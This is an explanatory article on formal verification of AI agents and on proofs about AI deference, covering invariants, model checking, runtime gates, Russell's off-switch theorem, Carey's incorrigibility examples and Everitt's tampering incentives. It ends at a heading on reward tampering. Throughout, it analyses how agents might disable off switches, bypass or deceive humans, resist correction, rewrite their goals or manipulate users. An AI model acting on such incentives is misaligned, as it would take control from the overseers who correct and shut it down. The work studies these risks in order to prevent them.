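# Formal verification of AI agent behaviour: what can be proved, and why deployed systems as a whole are out of reach

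## What a proof about an agent consists of

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a system meets a precisely stated requirement. Chip designers routinely use it, and researchers now also apply it to AI agents. An agent is any system that repeatedly observes its surroundings and chooses actions, such as a warehouse robot or a language model that reads invoices and moves money. The requirement is often a prohibition, such as never taking a certain kind of action without permission.

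Most developers check their software by testing it, which covers only the runs they try. A proof covers every run that a mathematical model of the system allows. In *Notes on Structured Programming*, the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra (1970) gave the example of a machine at his university with a circuit for multiplying two 27-bit integers. The circuit accepts 2⁵⁴ different pairs of numbers, and at some tens of microseconds per multiplication, testing them all would have taken more than 10,000 years. Complete testing is still impractical on faster hardware, because a 64-bit multiplier accepts 2¹²⁸ pairs, which would take about 10²² years at a billion multiplications per second. Dijkstra concluded that testing can reveal bugs but can never establish that none remain. Establishing that requires reasoning from the structure of the circuit or program.

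Testing yields statistical evidence. If a self-driving car covers a million miles without a test driver stepping in, its failure rate under the same conditions is probably below one per million miles. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), which argues that AI systems should come with proofs, gives this example and adds that the conditions may change, since other drivers may grow more aggressive around such cars. Some users of AI systems also deliberately look for the runs that testers missed. ChatGPT's release followed months of detailed evaluation, but users found ways around its precautions within a day.

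### The parts of a proof

A proof about an agent usually concerns its policy, the rule, program or neural network by which the agent chooses its next action. Each run produces a trace, the recorded sequence of the agent's observations and actions. The specification is the requirement to be proved, written in a formal language that makes it unambiguous whether a given trace satisfies it.

Properties of agents are often written in temporal logic, which adds operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until" to ordinary logic. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, reviewed 38 studies of language-model agents and found temporal logic in 13, more than any other formalism. One of their examples is G(¬auth ⇒ ¬access), where G stands for "globally". The formula means that at every moment, if the agent has not authenticated, it does not access the data.

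A proof also needs a world model, the mathematical description of the agent's surroundings that the proof assumes. Dalrymple and colleagues observe that without one, a proof can relate the agent's inputs to its outputs (given this message, it issues no payment order) but not to outcomes (the supplier receives the money once). The last component is the verifier, the procedure that checks whether the system meets the specification under the world model. The theorem has the form "this policy, in this world, satisfies this requirement", so if the policy, world or requirement changes, the result must be checked again.

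### A payment agent with four states

Suppose a company has an agent that pays invoices, one at a time, under the rule "never pay before approval". Lecture slides from RWTH Aachen, a German technical university, model a drinks machine as a handful of states with transitions between them, and the same method works here. The payment agent has four states:

- Idle: there is no invoice in hand. The agent starts here.
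- Waiting: the agent has asked a person to approve the current invoice.
- Approved: the agent is free to pay.
- Paid: the money has gone out.

Five transitions connect the states. To prove the rule, we look for an invariant, a statement that is true in every state the agent can reach. A suitable invariant is that *whenever the agent is in Approved or Paid, a person has approved the current invoice*. It holds at the start because the agent is in Idle and the invariant concerns only Approved and Paid. We must then check that no transition can take the agent from a situation where the invariant holds to one where it fails.

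| Transition | What happens | Why the invariant still holds |
|---|---|---|
| Idle → Waiting | An invoice arrives and the agent asks for approval | The invariant demands nothing in Waiting |
| Waiting → Approved | The person approves | The approval has just happened |
| Waiting → Idle | The person refuses | The invariant demands nothing in Idle |
| Approved → Paid | The agent pays | The approval came earlier, and paying does not undo it |
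| Paid → Idle | The agent closes the file | The invariant demands nothing in Idle |

The invariant holds at the start and every step preserves it, so by mathematical induction it holds after any number of steps. The agent can pay only from the Approved state, and in that state a person has always approved the invoice, so the rule holds.

Even in this small example, a proof takes far less work than exhaustive testing. Each invoice ends in payment or refusal, so 54 invoices in a row can produce 2⁵⁴ different traces, the same number of cases that made Dijkstra's multiplier impractical to test exhaustively. The proof's five short checks cover all of these traces and all longer ones.

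The invariant has to cover Approved as well as Paid. The shorter, more obvious statement, "in Paid, a person has approved the current invoice", is also true, but the step-by-step check fails on it. That statement gives no information about Approved, so when the check reaches the transition from Approved to Paid, nothing guarantees that an approval came first.

Now suppose a programmer, tired of late fees, adds a sixth transition: if the person has not answered within 24 hours, the agent moves from Waiting to Approved. The check fails at once, since the agent can now be in Approved with no approval from anybody. The failure comes with a counterexample, a concrete trace that breaks the rule:

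Idle → (invoice arrives) → Waiting → (24 hours pass) → Approved → (agent pays) → Paid

The payment step is the same as in a correct run and starts from the same state. Only the history before it is wrong. A tester whose colleague always answers within the day would never see the fault.

The proof's guarantee depends on the accuracy of its world model, which here includes the assumption that only an authorised person can cause the event "the person approves". If a fraudster forges the approval message, the theorem remains true of the model, but the money is still lost. The computer scientist Donald Knuth made the general point in 1977, when he warned readers that his code might contain bugs because he had "only proved it correct, not tried it" (quoted in University of Washington lecture slides, 2014).

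### Safety and liveness

"Never pay before approval" is a safety property, which requires that something never happens. A liveness property, such as "every invoice is eventually paid or refused", requires that something eventually happens. *CaMeLoT* (2026) includes both kinds in its rules for an agent that works as a junior security analyst. One rule requires human approval before any strong action, such as disabling an account. Another requires the agent to eventually isolate the affected computer from the network.

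The exact definitions of safety and liveness come from *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985), which treats an execution as an infinite sequence of states (a program that stops repeats its last state forever) and a property as a set of such sequences. A property P is a safety property if every execution that violates P has some finite beginning after which no continuation can satisfy P. The violation therefore happens at an identifiable point. P is a liveness property if every finite beginning has some continuation that satisfies P.

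So a finite trace can show that an agent has violated a safety property, as the late-fee trace does, but not that it has violated a liveness property. An invoice that has been in Waiting for a year may still get its answer tomorrow. Alpern and Schneider also proved that every property combines one safety property and one liveness property. For example, "The agent pays this invoice, and not before approval" combines the safety property that the agent never pays the invoice before approval with the liveness property that it eventually pays it.

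Both halves matter, because an agent that never pays anyone satisfies the ban. They also call for different proofs, and *Recognizing Safety and Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1986) made this connection precise. Safety needs an invariant, while liveness needs a well-foundedness argument, which uses a quantity that every step lowers and that cannot fall forever. For the original payment agent, Waiting can have the value 2, Approved the value 1, and a paid or refused invoice the value 0. Each step lowers the value, so every invoice gets settled, provided the world model assumes that the person eventually answers and the agent eventually takes its next step.

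Writers on AI often use "safety" more loosely. Dalrymple and colleagues use it for any of the most important requirements on a system. Dantas and colleagues call any temporal-logic formula about an agent's plan a "safety property", including formulas that Alpern and Schneider would class as liveness.

### Checking by search and by deduction

Model checking is the automatic method. Clarke and Emerson in the United States and Sifakis in France introduced it independently in papers of 1981, according to *Model Checking*, their 2007 Turing Award lecture. For a safety property, the simplest version is a search that begins with the starting state, adds every state reachable in one step, then every state reachable in two, and continues until it finds no new states. If it reaches a forbidden state, the path to that state is a counterexample.

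For the payment agent, the program has to track both the state and whether a person has approved the current invoice, which gives eight possible combinations. Only four are reachable in the original design. The 24-hour rule makes six reachable, and the two added combinations are exactly the ones the invariant rules out. Exhaustive search works well for a model this small, but the number of states grows quickly as agents are added. Ten such agents side by side have 4¹⁰ joint states, or over a million. Specialists call this growth "state explosion".

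*RECEIPT* (2026) applies search and testing to one design, a protocol between a language-model agent and a running program that may exit between any two steps. Two model checkers explored every order in which the modelled steps can occur. Five of the seven required properties failed without the protocol's rules, and none failed with them. When a rule was removed, both checkers returned the shortest counterexample. With the rules off, tests on real processes produced four of the seven forbidden orders. The checkers also confirmed that useful actions, such as replying to a program that is still running, remained possible, so the protocol does not meet its safety requirements merely by doing nothing.

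In theorem proving, a person or a program uses rules of logic to derive the requirement from the definitions, often with software that checks each line. The system may have infinitely many states. In a small example from Dijkstra, a program holds two numbers, r and d, with 0 ≤ r < d. It halves d and then, if d ≤ r, subtracts d from r. The proof that 0 ≤ r < d still holds afterwards has two cases. After the halving, 0 ≤ r < 2d. If r is now at least d, the subtraction brings it below d and leaves it at 0 or above. If r is less than d, the condition already holds and the program leaves r unchanged. These two cases cover every possible starting pair, which no search could do because there are infinitely many.

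A verifier is sound if it never approves a system that violates the specification, and complete if it approves every system that meets it. Soundness alone does not make a verifier useful, since one that rejects every system is sound. A verifier that tried only the shorter invariant for the payment agent and then stopped would also be sound, but it would be incomplete because it would reject a correct design. No verifier that always finishes can be both sound and complete for programs in general, so designers usually keep soundness and accept some false alarms.

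### Four things a proof can be about

The claim "researchers have proved the agent safe" could be about any of four quite different objects. A theorem about one does not carry over to another without further argument, and the evidence is strong for some and absent for others.

Some theorems concern an idealised agent, defined by its objective rather than by its code. The mathematician assumes that the agent always picks the action with the best expected result by some measure, then derives how any such agent must behave. The computer scientists Stuart Russell, Tom Everitt and their co-authors have proved theorems of this type. These theorems hold for everything that fits the definition, however it works inside, but whether a particular real machine fits is an open question.

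A proof can instead concern a particular program or network. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) gives the example of GWENDOLEN, a programming language for agents with explicit beliefs and intentions. Its companion model checker, AJPF, examines the same code that the agent will later run. It can check, for example, that the agent will eventually believe it has reached its goal location. This does not prove that the robot will actually get there, which depends on its sensors and the terrain.

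Agents built on language models make it harder to identify what this kind of proof must cover. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, distinguishes agents that execute a policy fixed at design time from agents that work out a course of action during the run. Engineers can analyse a fixed policy before deployment because it already determines the response to each situation. When an agent works out its actions during the run, only the network that generates them exists beforehand. The network's weights may well be frozen, but a proof would have to cover every course of action it might generate, including its use of tools whose effects nobody has fully modelled.

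That difficulty is one reason to prove something about a gate rather than about the agent. The gate is a monitor, a program that checks each action during a run and can block it. It has to keep track of earlier actions. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) includes the rule "refund only after a policy check" and a trace that breaks it even though each call is legitimate by itself, so a gate that checks each call in isolation lets the trace through. If every action must pass through the gate, a proof about a short piece of ordinary code can hold however erratic the model is.

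Such a proof has its own assumptions. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) models an approval gate for language-model agents in Lean 4, software that checks mathematical proofs, and proves the gate safe by induction over events, much as in the payment example. The proof assumes that whoever issues the approvals is honest, and it does not show that the approval service records them correctly. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) makes a fair case that such proofs are still useful, because securing only the parts that engineers can define formally removes many of the ways in which an agent could exploit the system around it.

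The fourth object is a whole deployment, including all its agents, tools, data and people. For the payment agent, that includes the mail system that carries the approvals, the manager who approves invoices without opening them, and perhaps a second agent from another supplier with access to the same bank account. The company's real requirement is something like "we do not pay fraudulent invoices". Proving that would require a formal definition of fraud and a world model that includes the manager.

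## Russell's proofs that a machine unsure of its goal defers to people

Stuart Russell, of the University of California, Berkeley, wants AI systems to be "provably beneficial", with formal guarantees that they will make people better off. In the talk *AI: What If We Succeed?*, Russell (2024) said he had spent over a decade looking for a mathematical problem whose solution would please people however well a machine solved it. In his best candidate, the machine must serve human preferences without knowing exactly what they are. He also wants developers to prove that their systems will never do certain clearly forbidden things.

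Both ideas have roots in a research agenda by Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016), *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, which was the basis for an open letter with over 8,000 signatures. The agenda distinguishes verification ("Did I build the system right?") from validity ("Did I build the right system?"), and adds security against attackers and human control of the running system. In its notation, a verified agent meets requirements ψ as long as its environment satisfies assumptions φ, so it can still do harm if φ is false or ψ is badly chosen. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner required to collect as much dirt as possible can dump its dirt and collect it again. Nobody can prove that ψ is right, because that would require a formal definition of "beneficial". One of the agenda's long-term hopes is to show rigorously that a system cannot take certain kinds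 of actions, which is a more modest goal.

Russell proposes to address the problem of a badly chosen ψ by not writing the goal down. His 2017 slides (Russell, in *Provably Beneficial AI*) give three principles. The robot's only objective is to realise human values, it starts out uncertain what those values are, and its best source of information about them is human behaviour. The slides also state a "desired theorem", that the human is provably better off with the robot.

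### Assistance games

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) turned these principles into a two-player game, now usually called an assistance game. A human and a robot act in a shared world and receive the same reward, which depends on a parameter θ. The human knows θ, but the robot has only a belief about it (a probability distribution over its possible values), which it updates as it watches the human act.

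In their example, the human and the robot make paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple 1 − θ. The human moves first and can make two items. The robot can then make 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.49, a slight preference for staples, and the robot initially treats all values from 0 to 1 as equally likely. A human working alone would make two staples. A robot that assumes it is watching such a person learns only that θ is below 0.5. It takes the average, 0.25, and makes 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the human makes one of each instead, those two items are worth 0.02 less, but the robot concludes that paperclips and staples are about equally valuable and makes 50 of each, worth 50. Teaching the robot therefore produces more total value, although nothing in the reward specifies teaching.

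General algorithms for games in which two players hold private information take doubly exponential time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that an assistance game is easier to solve because θ is the only private information. The game reduces to a POMDP, a decision problem for a single agent that cannot see the whole state. This POMDP has one hidden state for each pair of a world state and a value of θ. POMDPs are still intractable at any realistic size.

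### The off-switch theorem

The programme's best-known result is about shutdown. A machine with a fixed goal has a reason to disable its off switch because, as Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues asked when a machine would have a reason to leave the switch alone.

The robot in their game can take an action worth U to the human. The human knows U, and the robot has only a belief about it. The robot has three moves:

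- Act at once, bypassing the human, which yields U.
- Switch itself off, which yields 0.
- Propose the action and wait. The human then allows it, which yields U, or switches the robot off, which yields 0.

Without the human, the robot can expect at best max(E[U], 0), where E stands for the average over its belief. A rational human allows the action when U is positive and presses the switch when U is negative. Waiting therefore yields the larger of U and 0 in every case, and is worth E[max(U, 0)] on average. Since max(U, 0) is never smaller than U and never smaller than 0, its average cannot be smaller than either average:

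E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

If the robot assigns some probability to both positive and negative values of U, the inequality is strict, and waiting is the only optimal move. The gain from waiting is the value of the information in the human's decision.

Suppose the robot believes that U is +10 with probability 0.9 and −5 with probability 0.1.

| Robot's move | Yield if U = +10 | Yield if U = −5 | Expected value |
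|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 10 | −5 | 8.5 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait, human never errs | 10 | 0 | 9.0 |
| Wait, human errs 10% of the time | 9 | −0.5 | 8.05 |

If the human never errs, waiting for their decision gains the robot 0.5, which is the 10% chance of avoiding a loss of 5. If the human errs one time in ten, the robot does better acting alone, and the same calculation now favours disabling the off switch. At an error rate e, waiting is worth 9 − 9.5e, so the robot defers only if the human errs less than once in 19 decisions. If the robot becomes 99% sure that the action is good, it defers only if the human errs less than about once in 200.

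Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derived a general version of this trade-off for a robot whose belief is a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The incentive to wait is

Δ = σ² · E[π′(U)] − |μ| · P(correction)

where π(U) is the probability that the human allows an action worth U, and π′ is the slope of that function. The first term is large when the robot is unsure and the human's choices follow U closely. The second is what the robot would lose if the human overruled its best guess at random, as a lightning strike might. Their example of a robot that should not defer is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone.

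In simulations, giving the robot more doubt than the evidence warranted strengthened its incentive to wait but made it less useful, and the loss grew with the number of actions it could choose from. Designers therefore cannot simply make the robot as unsure as possible. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), which Everitt co-wrote, drops the bell-curve assumption and covers any belief and any pattern of human error. The robot's choice then depends on just five statistics.

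### What the theorem assumes

The proof takes three lines because the set-up does most of the work. It assumes the following:

- The robot's payoff is exactly the human's payoff.
- The robot's belief is correct, in that it follows from a sound prior and a correct model of how human choices relate to U.
- The human knows U and acts on it with few errors.
- The robot has no relevant information that the human lacks.
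- Asking is free. In the example, the robot would act alone if an interruption cost more than 0.5.
- There is one round, and the human's decision is the only source of information about U.
- The robot actually maximises expected value.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues themselves pointed out the weakness in the sixth assumption. A robot that could learn about U in some other way might disable the switch, learn what it needs, and then decide. Similarly, a robot that works with someone for years becomes less uncertain as it learns, so it has less reason to defer.

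The last assumption matters most for existing systems. *The Veto Variable* (2026) analyses agents that treat their goal as settled, so a human veto gives them no information and only hinders them. It argues that these agents, which are exactly the ones the off-switch theorem excludes, will resist oversight. No theorem shows that training a language model produces an agent that is uncertain about human preferences in the way the off-switch theorem requires.

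Other work changes the model of the human. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) criticises an earlier reformulation in which the robot never learns the human's preferences, and allows for bounded rationality and incomplete preferences, where a person cannot compare some options. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) rebuilds the game within decision theory and also allows for incomplete preferences.

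### When the robot's beliefs are wrong

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, showed how a single programming error can defeat the theorem. In one example, a risky action is worth 2 − 52θ and a cautious one is worth 1, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. One robot in ten has a sign error in its reward function and calculates the risky action's value as 2 + 52θ. When θ is 1, the risky action is worth −50, but the faulty robot values it at 54.

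This robot is uncertain about θ, as the theory recommends, but the uncertainty does not help. Human instructions can only inform it about θ, and it prefers the risky action whichever value θ has, so even a shutdown command fails. The disaster happens in 5% of cases and lowers the average result by 2.5, while the remaining cases can add at most 1.9. The human would therefore be better off without the robot, which is the opposite of what Russell wants to prove.

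Carey then considered a robot hard-coded to obey the shutdown command. The human can now order the cautious action and switch off any robot that disobeys, which gives an average of 0.9. But the faulty robot still avoids the states in which the command works if it can. Carey concluded that shutdown should depend on one small verified module, so that it still works when the prior or the reward function is wrong.

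Supporters of assistance games have partial replies. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues advised designers to represent uncertainty accurately and left the problem of wrong models to future work. A follow-up by Smitha Milli and co-authors, including Russell, proposed that the robot first obey for a trial period and check how well its model predicts the human's orders. Carey objected that this kind of check catches only some errors and leaves the robot uncorrectable on the rest. Russell's workshop slides, *A Brief Summary of Research on Provably Beneficial AI*, list a related problem as a current topic, which is what safety margin a robot needs if it may be unaware of some dimensions of human utility. Carey's objection seems partly right, because program verification compares code with a specification, and in an assistance game the reward function is part of that specification, so a sign error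 in it can pass every check.

Even without a bug, a robot can build the wrong thing because it starts with a wrong belief. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fisac, 2026) describes a human and a robot building one of two shapes from blocks. At one stage the human's shape requires a block at the side, while the other shape could take its next block at the side or on top. Placing a block at the side is therefore only weak evidence of which shape the human wants. If the robot starts with probability b on the correct shape, it ends with at most 2b/(1 + b), which is below one half whenever b is below one third. A robot that starts more than two-thirds sure of the wrong shape will therefore build it whatever the human does.

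They propose that the robot treat each of the human's moves as a deliberate signal from someone who knows the robot is watching. They prove that this resolves the robot's uncertainty in one step, and lets the human correct it whatever the robot believed at the start, in a class of games where every goal can have its own distinguishing action.

### When the robot knows things the human does not

The original theorem gives the human all the relevant information. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, a paper that Russell co-wrote, removed that assumption and kept the human perfectly rational. In their main example, a person wants to delete some files. The person knows which version of the operating system is running, and the assistant knows whether its deletion code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the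 code yields:

| Operating system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, the person should refuse on version 1.0, where the average payoff from running the code is −1, and agree on version 2.0, where it is +2. The expected payoff is then 1. It rises to 7/4 if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and waits only when the code is modern, while the person makes the same choices as before. This is the unique best pair of policies, so an assistant with exactly the right goal bypasses a perfectly rational person half the time.

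The assistant still defers if the person knows everything it knows, or if it can communicate everything it has observed. Short of that, giving the person more information or letting the assistant say more can make the assistant defer less. Garber and colleagues describe a variant with three operating-system versions. When the person sees only the first digit of the version number, the assistant always defers. When the person sees the full number, the best payoff rises from 1 to 4/3, but the assistant now runs one type of code without asking. In other cases, letting the assistant send one more message changes its best policy from always deferring to almost never deferring.

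These policies maximise the human's payoff by definition, but Garber and colleagues argue that a payoff function may leave out part of what people care about, so a machine that avoids shutdown to raise the payoff could still do harm. They also cite earlier work, also co-written by Russell, showing that hidden information can give an assistant a reason to tamper with what the human observes. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) notes that partially observable games also belong to the harder class of two-player problems, so the computational saving from having only one secret disappears.

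Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, responds by replacing the reliance on uncertainty with five separate utilities, ranked by weight: deference, keeping the off switch usable, truthfulness, avoiding irreversible effects, and last the task itself. Waiting for the human scores +1 on deference and acting alone scores −1, and the weights are far enough apart that no gain on the task can make up for the loss in deference. Nayebi proves that the agent waits regardless of what it or the human knows. If engineers learn the utilities from data, he shows that the probability of a violation in a single round is at most proportional to the learning error.

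The result is nearly true by construction, which is part of its appeal. It leaves open whether a trained network has learned these utilities accurately, including in situations unlike its training data. Nayebi also proves that an agent can obey every shutdown command and still leave people worse off, unless the person in charge reliably presses the switch when shutdown is the better choice.

*Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020), another paper Russell co-wrote, points out that impossibility theorems from voting theory apply when one robot serves several humans. People may then misrepresent their preferences to get more of the robot's help, although they are less tempted to do so if they lose something by making misleading choices. In 2024, Russell said he expected that several machines playing assistance games would not get in each other's way, but he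 called this a "folk theorem" that his group had not yet properly formulated or proved.

### How far the solvers have scaled

For years researchers solved only toy assistance games, typically with around ten possible goals or fewer. In *AssistanceZero* (2025), Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, again including Russell, moved to the video game Minecraft. An assistant helps a player build a house without seeing the plan, which could be any of more than 10⁴⁰⁰. The standard learning algorithm PPO was almost useless at this task. The AssistanceZero algorithm instead trains a network to predict both the goal and the human's next action, then uses those predictions to search ahead.

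With a simulated player, AssistanceZero built about 26% of the house and cut the player's actions from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to imitate a human expert built about 3%. Real players rated AssistanceZero 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 1.7 for the imitation-trained assistant and 4.0 for a human expert. When a player broke one or two misplaced blocks, AssistanceZero often removed the others itself.

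Laidlaw and colleagues left language-model training to future work. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) applied the framework to language-model assistants at run time. Exact solvers cannot handle goals expressed in ordinary language, so a language model proposes what the user might mean and scores how well each guess fits the conversation. The program then simulates possible answers to a question and asks it only if the expected improvement exceeds the penalty for asking. On household tasks with simulated users, it satisfied 56–59% of preferences, against 44% for a model fine-tuned to ask questions, with roughly a fifth as many questions. General-purpose reasoning agents asked for fewer clarifications as their reasoning effort increased.

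*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives efficient algorithms for a repeated version of the assistance game. Over T rounds, their total shortfall relative to about 63% of the benchmark grows roughly as T^(3/4), so the average shortfall per round tends to zero.

The practical systems are more useful, but the off-switch theorem does not cover them. It holds only for a robot whose beliefs are correct, and these systems get their beliefs from a trained network or a language model's guesses, which can be wrong.

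### Red lines and proof-carrying code

Russell's policy proposal, which does not depend on assistance games, would require developers to prove in advance that their systems cannot cross certain red lines, much as makers of aircraft and medicines must show that their products are safe. In the 2024 talk he said that "safe" is too vague and too dependent on culture for anyone to demand a proof of it, but that some behaviour is obviously unacceptable and easier to define. His examples were AI systems that copy themselves without permission, break into other computers, or advise terrorists on building biological weapons. A detector that nobody can remove, connected to an off switch, would serve as a backup.

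Some developers would ignore such a law, so Russell also wants computers to refuse software that arrives without a proof. He would build on proof-carrying code, which George Necula and Peter Lee developed at Carnegie Mellon University in the 1990s. The recipient of a program publishes a safety policy, and the supplier sends the program with a proof that it complies. A small checker on the recipient's machine works out from the program itself what the proof must establish, and the machine runs the program only if every step of the proof is valid.

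The payment agent with four states shows why this can work. Finding the right invariant took some thought, but once the supplier includes it, the recipient only has to check the starting state and five transitions, and doesn't have to trust the supplier. If someone adds the 24-hour rule while the program is in transit, the old proof no longer fits and the checker rejects the program.

Russell would put the checker in hardware, so that each chip could check software without a central authority issuing certificates. Approved software might be designed not to run on chips that lack the checker, which would push people to switch quickly to chips that have it.

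Applying the plan to a trained neural network raises difficulties that Necula and Lee's method was not designed to solve. The first is defining the red line in terms a checker can use. A ban on unauthorised copying could perhaps be written as a rule about reading the weight files and sending data over the network. But whether a text advises terrorists depends on what it means and who is reading it, and no formal language yet captures either.

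The proof would also have to cover the weights, the large tables of numbers that a language model's fairly short program multiplies. A supplier could prove that this program never writes outside its own memory, but the proof would be equally valid for a harmless model and a dangerous one. The difference between them lies in the weights, so hardware that checked only the program would let both run.

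Someone also has to find the proof. A programmer who designs a payment agent usually knows why it works and can write the reason down as an invariant, but training produces billions of weights with no such explanation. Further training changes the weights, so each round requires a new proof. For rules about copying or network access, a verified monitor around the neural network looks more promising because its proof doesn't have to cover the weights.

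Russell accepts that developers cannot give high-confidence guarantees for today's systems, but he blames their choice of technology and sees no reason to relax the requirement for such guarantees. He compares the developers to an aviation industry that breeds ever larger birds to carry passengers, then complains when the regulator wants proof that the birds will not eat the passengers. The guaranteed safe AI paper, which he co-wrote, makes the broader case for proofs.

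Russell would rather build AI from parts that engineers understand, such as probabilistic programs, so that they can analyse the whole as they would a power station. He also suggests "formal oracles", which only choose the next valid step in a mathematical derivation. An oracle could state only what follows from what people gave it, so proving it safe should be fairly easy. It could help design a medicine or a safer car, but it would not act in the world by itself, as many companies now want agents to do.

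## Everitt's proofs that an agent has no reason to tamper

The off-switch theorem gives conditions under which a machine has a reason to accept shutdown. Tom Everitt of Google DeepMind and his co-authors study the related question of when an agent has a reason to interfere with its own goal or with the signal that scores its performance. Most of their results concern reinforcement learning, where a program or a person gives the agent a numerical reward after each step and the agent learns to maximize the total.

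### Three ways to value the future

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, describe an agent that plays chess through a text interface. Its utility function, which defines its goal, rewards legal moves and wins. Because of a bug in the interface, typing a certain command instead of a move replaces this utility function with one that gives every situation the maximum score of 1. Would an optimal agent type the command?

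In Everitt's model, each action combines a move in the world with a choice of the policy or utility function that the agent will use at the next step. The agent can make any such change at any time. Real agents can't modify themselves this freely, but a guarantee that holds for this agent also holds for one with fewer opportunities to change itself. The model weights utility that arrives k steps from now by γᵏ, where γ is between 0 and 1.

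Whether the agent types the command depends on how it calculates the value of a plan:

- A *hedonistic* agent scores future events with whatever utility function it will have by then.
- An *ignorant* agent scores them with its current utility function, and assumes that its current policy will go on choosing its actions even if it has just replaced that policy.
- A *realistic* agent also uses its current utility function, but correctly predicts what its modified self would do.

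Suppose that good chess earns 0.5 per move on average, aimless play earns 0.1, and γ is 0.9. A steady utility of x per move is then worth 10x in total. Counting from the next move, the three agents calculate:

| Agent | Value of playing on | Value of typing the command | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 5 | 10 | Rewrites its goal |
| Ignorant | 5 | 5 | Indifferent, so it may rewrite its goal by accident |
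| Realistic | 5 | 1 | Keeps its goal |

Everitt and colleagues proved a general theorem for each type. For a hedonistic agent, switching to the constant utility function is always optimal, because it yields 1/(1 − γ), the highest total possible. The agent's later actions may be unrelated to chess, and in the worst case it acts only to keep itself running. For an ignorant agent, self-modification never changes the value it calculates, so an optimal policy may include a harmful self-modification. If a realistic agent's initial policy is optimal, every policy it later adopts also chooses actions that are optimal by the original utility function.

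The last proof is an induction, like the one for the payment agent. Suppose the agent still acts optimally according to its original utility function at some step. A successor policy that acts worse after some possible observation has a lower expected value, since the agent assigns every observation a nonzero probability. The agent therefore doesn't choose that successor, and its next policy is optimal too. Bill Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) contains an earlier version, in which the agent modifies itself only for a strict gain. The 2016 theorem also covers agents that break ties arbitrarily.

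Everitt and colleagues call the realistic agent's good performance "nearly tautological" and point out two problems with the agent. It keeps its goal even when the goal is wrong, so it resists designers who try to correct it. It also may tamper with the information its utility function receives, even though it leaves the function itself alone. For example, it could alter the chess program to report wins that never happened.

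### Reading incentives from a diagram

Everitt's later work uses causal influence diagrams, which represent a decision problem as nodes joined by arrows. Square decision nodes represent the agent's choices, diamond-shaped utility nodes represent the quantities whose sum it maximises, and round chance nodes represent everything else. An arrow into a chance or utility node means one variable can directly affect another. An arrow into a decision node shows what the agent knows when it decides.

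Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, used these diagrams to define when an agent has a reason to control a variable X. Imagine changing the agent's decision only as far as its effect on X is concerned, and leaving all its other effects as they were. If some such change would alter the expected utility whichever optimal policy the agent follows, the agent has an "instrumental control incentive" on X. They proved that a diagram with one decision allows this incentive if and only if it contains a directed path of this form:

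decision → … → X → … → utility

The proof of the "only if" half, soundness, is short. If no path leads from the decision to X, the decision cannot change X, and if no path leads from X to a utility node, changing X cannot change the utility. Either way, the agent gains nothing by controlling X, whatever the system's numerical values. The "if" half, completeness, says that when a path runs from the decision through X to a utility node, some set of values that fits the diagram produces the incentive. No correct test that uses the diagram alone can therefore rule out the incentive in more cases.

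The criterion is therefore a sound and complete verifier for diagrams, and a diagram passes if the path is missing. The presence of the path doesn't prove that a particular system has the incentive, because an arrow only means that an effect is possible.

Their main safety example is a system that recommends posts to a user and maximises clicks. The designers want it to match the user's interests, but they don't want it to push the user towards stronger opinions that make clicks easier to get. The system chooses posts using a model of the user's original opinions. The posts affect clicks directly, and they also affect the user's later opinions, which in turn affect clicks:

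posts → influenced opinions → clicks (utility)

The path runs through the user's opinions, so the system may have an incentive to manipulate them. The system could also benefit if the user's *original* opinions were different, but no path leads from the decision to those opinions, so it has no control incentive on them.

In the redesigned system, the reward is the number of clicks that a separately trained model predicts from the user's original opinions. The posts still influence the user, but that branch no longer leads to utility:

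posts → predicted clicks (utility)
posts → influenced opinions

The system still has a reason to pick posts the user would like, but it gains nothing from changing the user. This works only if the model predicts the behaviour of the original user. Everitt and colleagues suggest training it to predict how many clicks each post would get if the user saw it on its own, so that the prediction excludes the effects of earlier posts.

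They also define a response incentive, which exists when every optimal policy responds to a variable. Designers may want an agent to have one for its shutdown button. In their fairness example, a university predicts applicants' grades from their gender and high school, and race affects which school an applicant attended. The predictor then has an incentive to respond to race, even though race is not one of its inputs. Removing high school from the inputs removes that incentive.

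The criteria cannot show which of two incentives is stronger, and they need a diagram that already has the right arrows. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023) notes that they cover only one agent making one decision, though that decision can be the choice of a whole policy. For diagrams with several decisions, even the simpler question of which observations are useful lacks a complete general answer. Carey (2024) describes his results in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* as a step towards one.

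### Tampering with the reward

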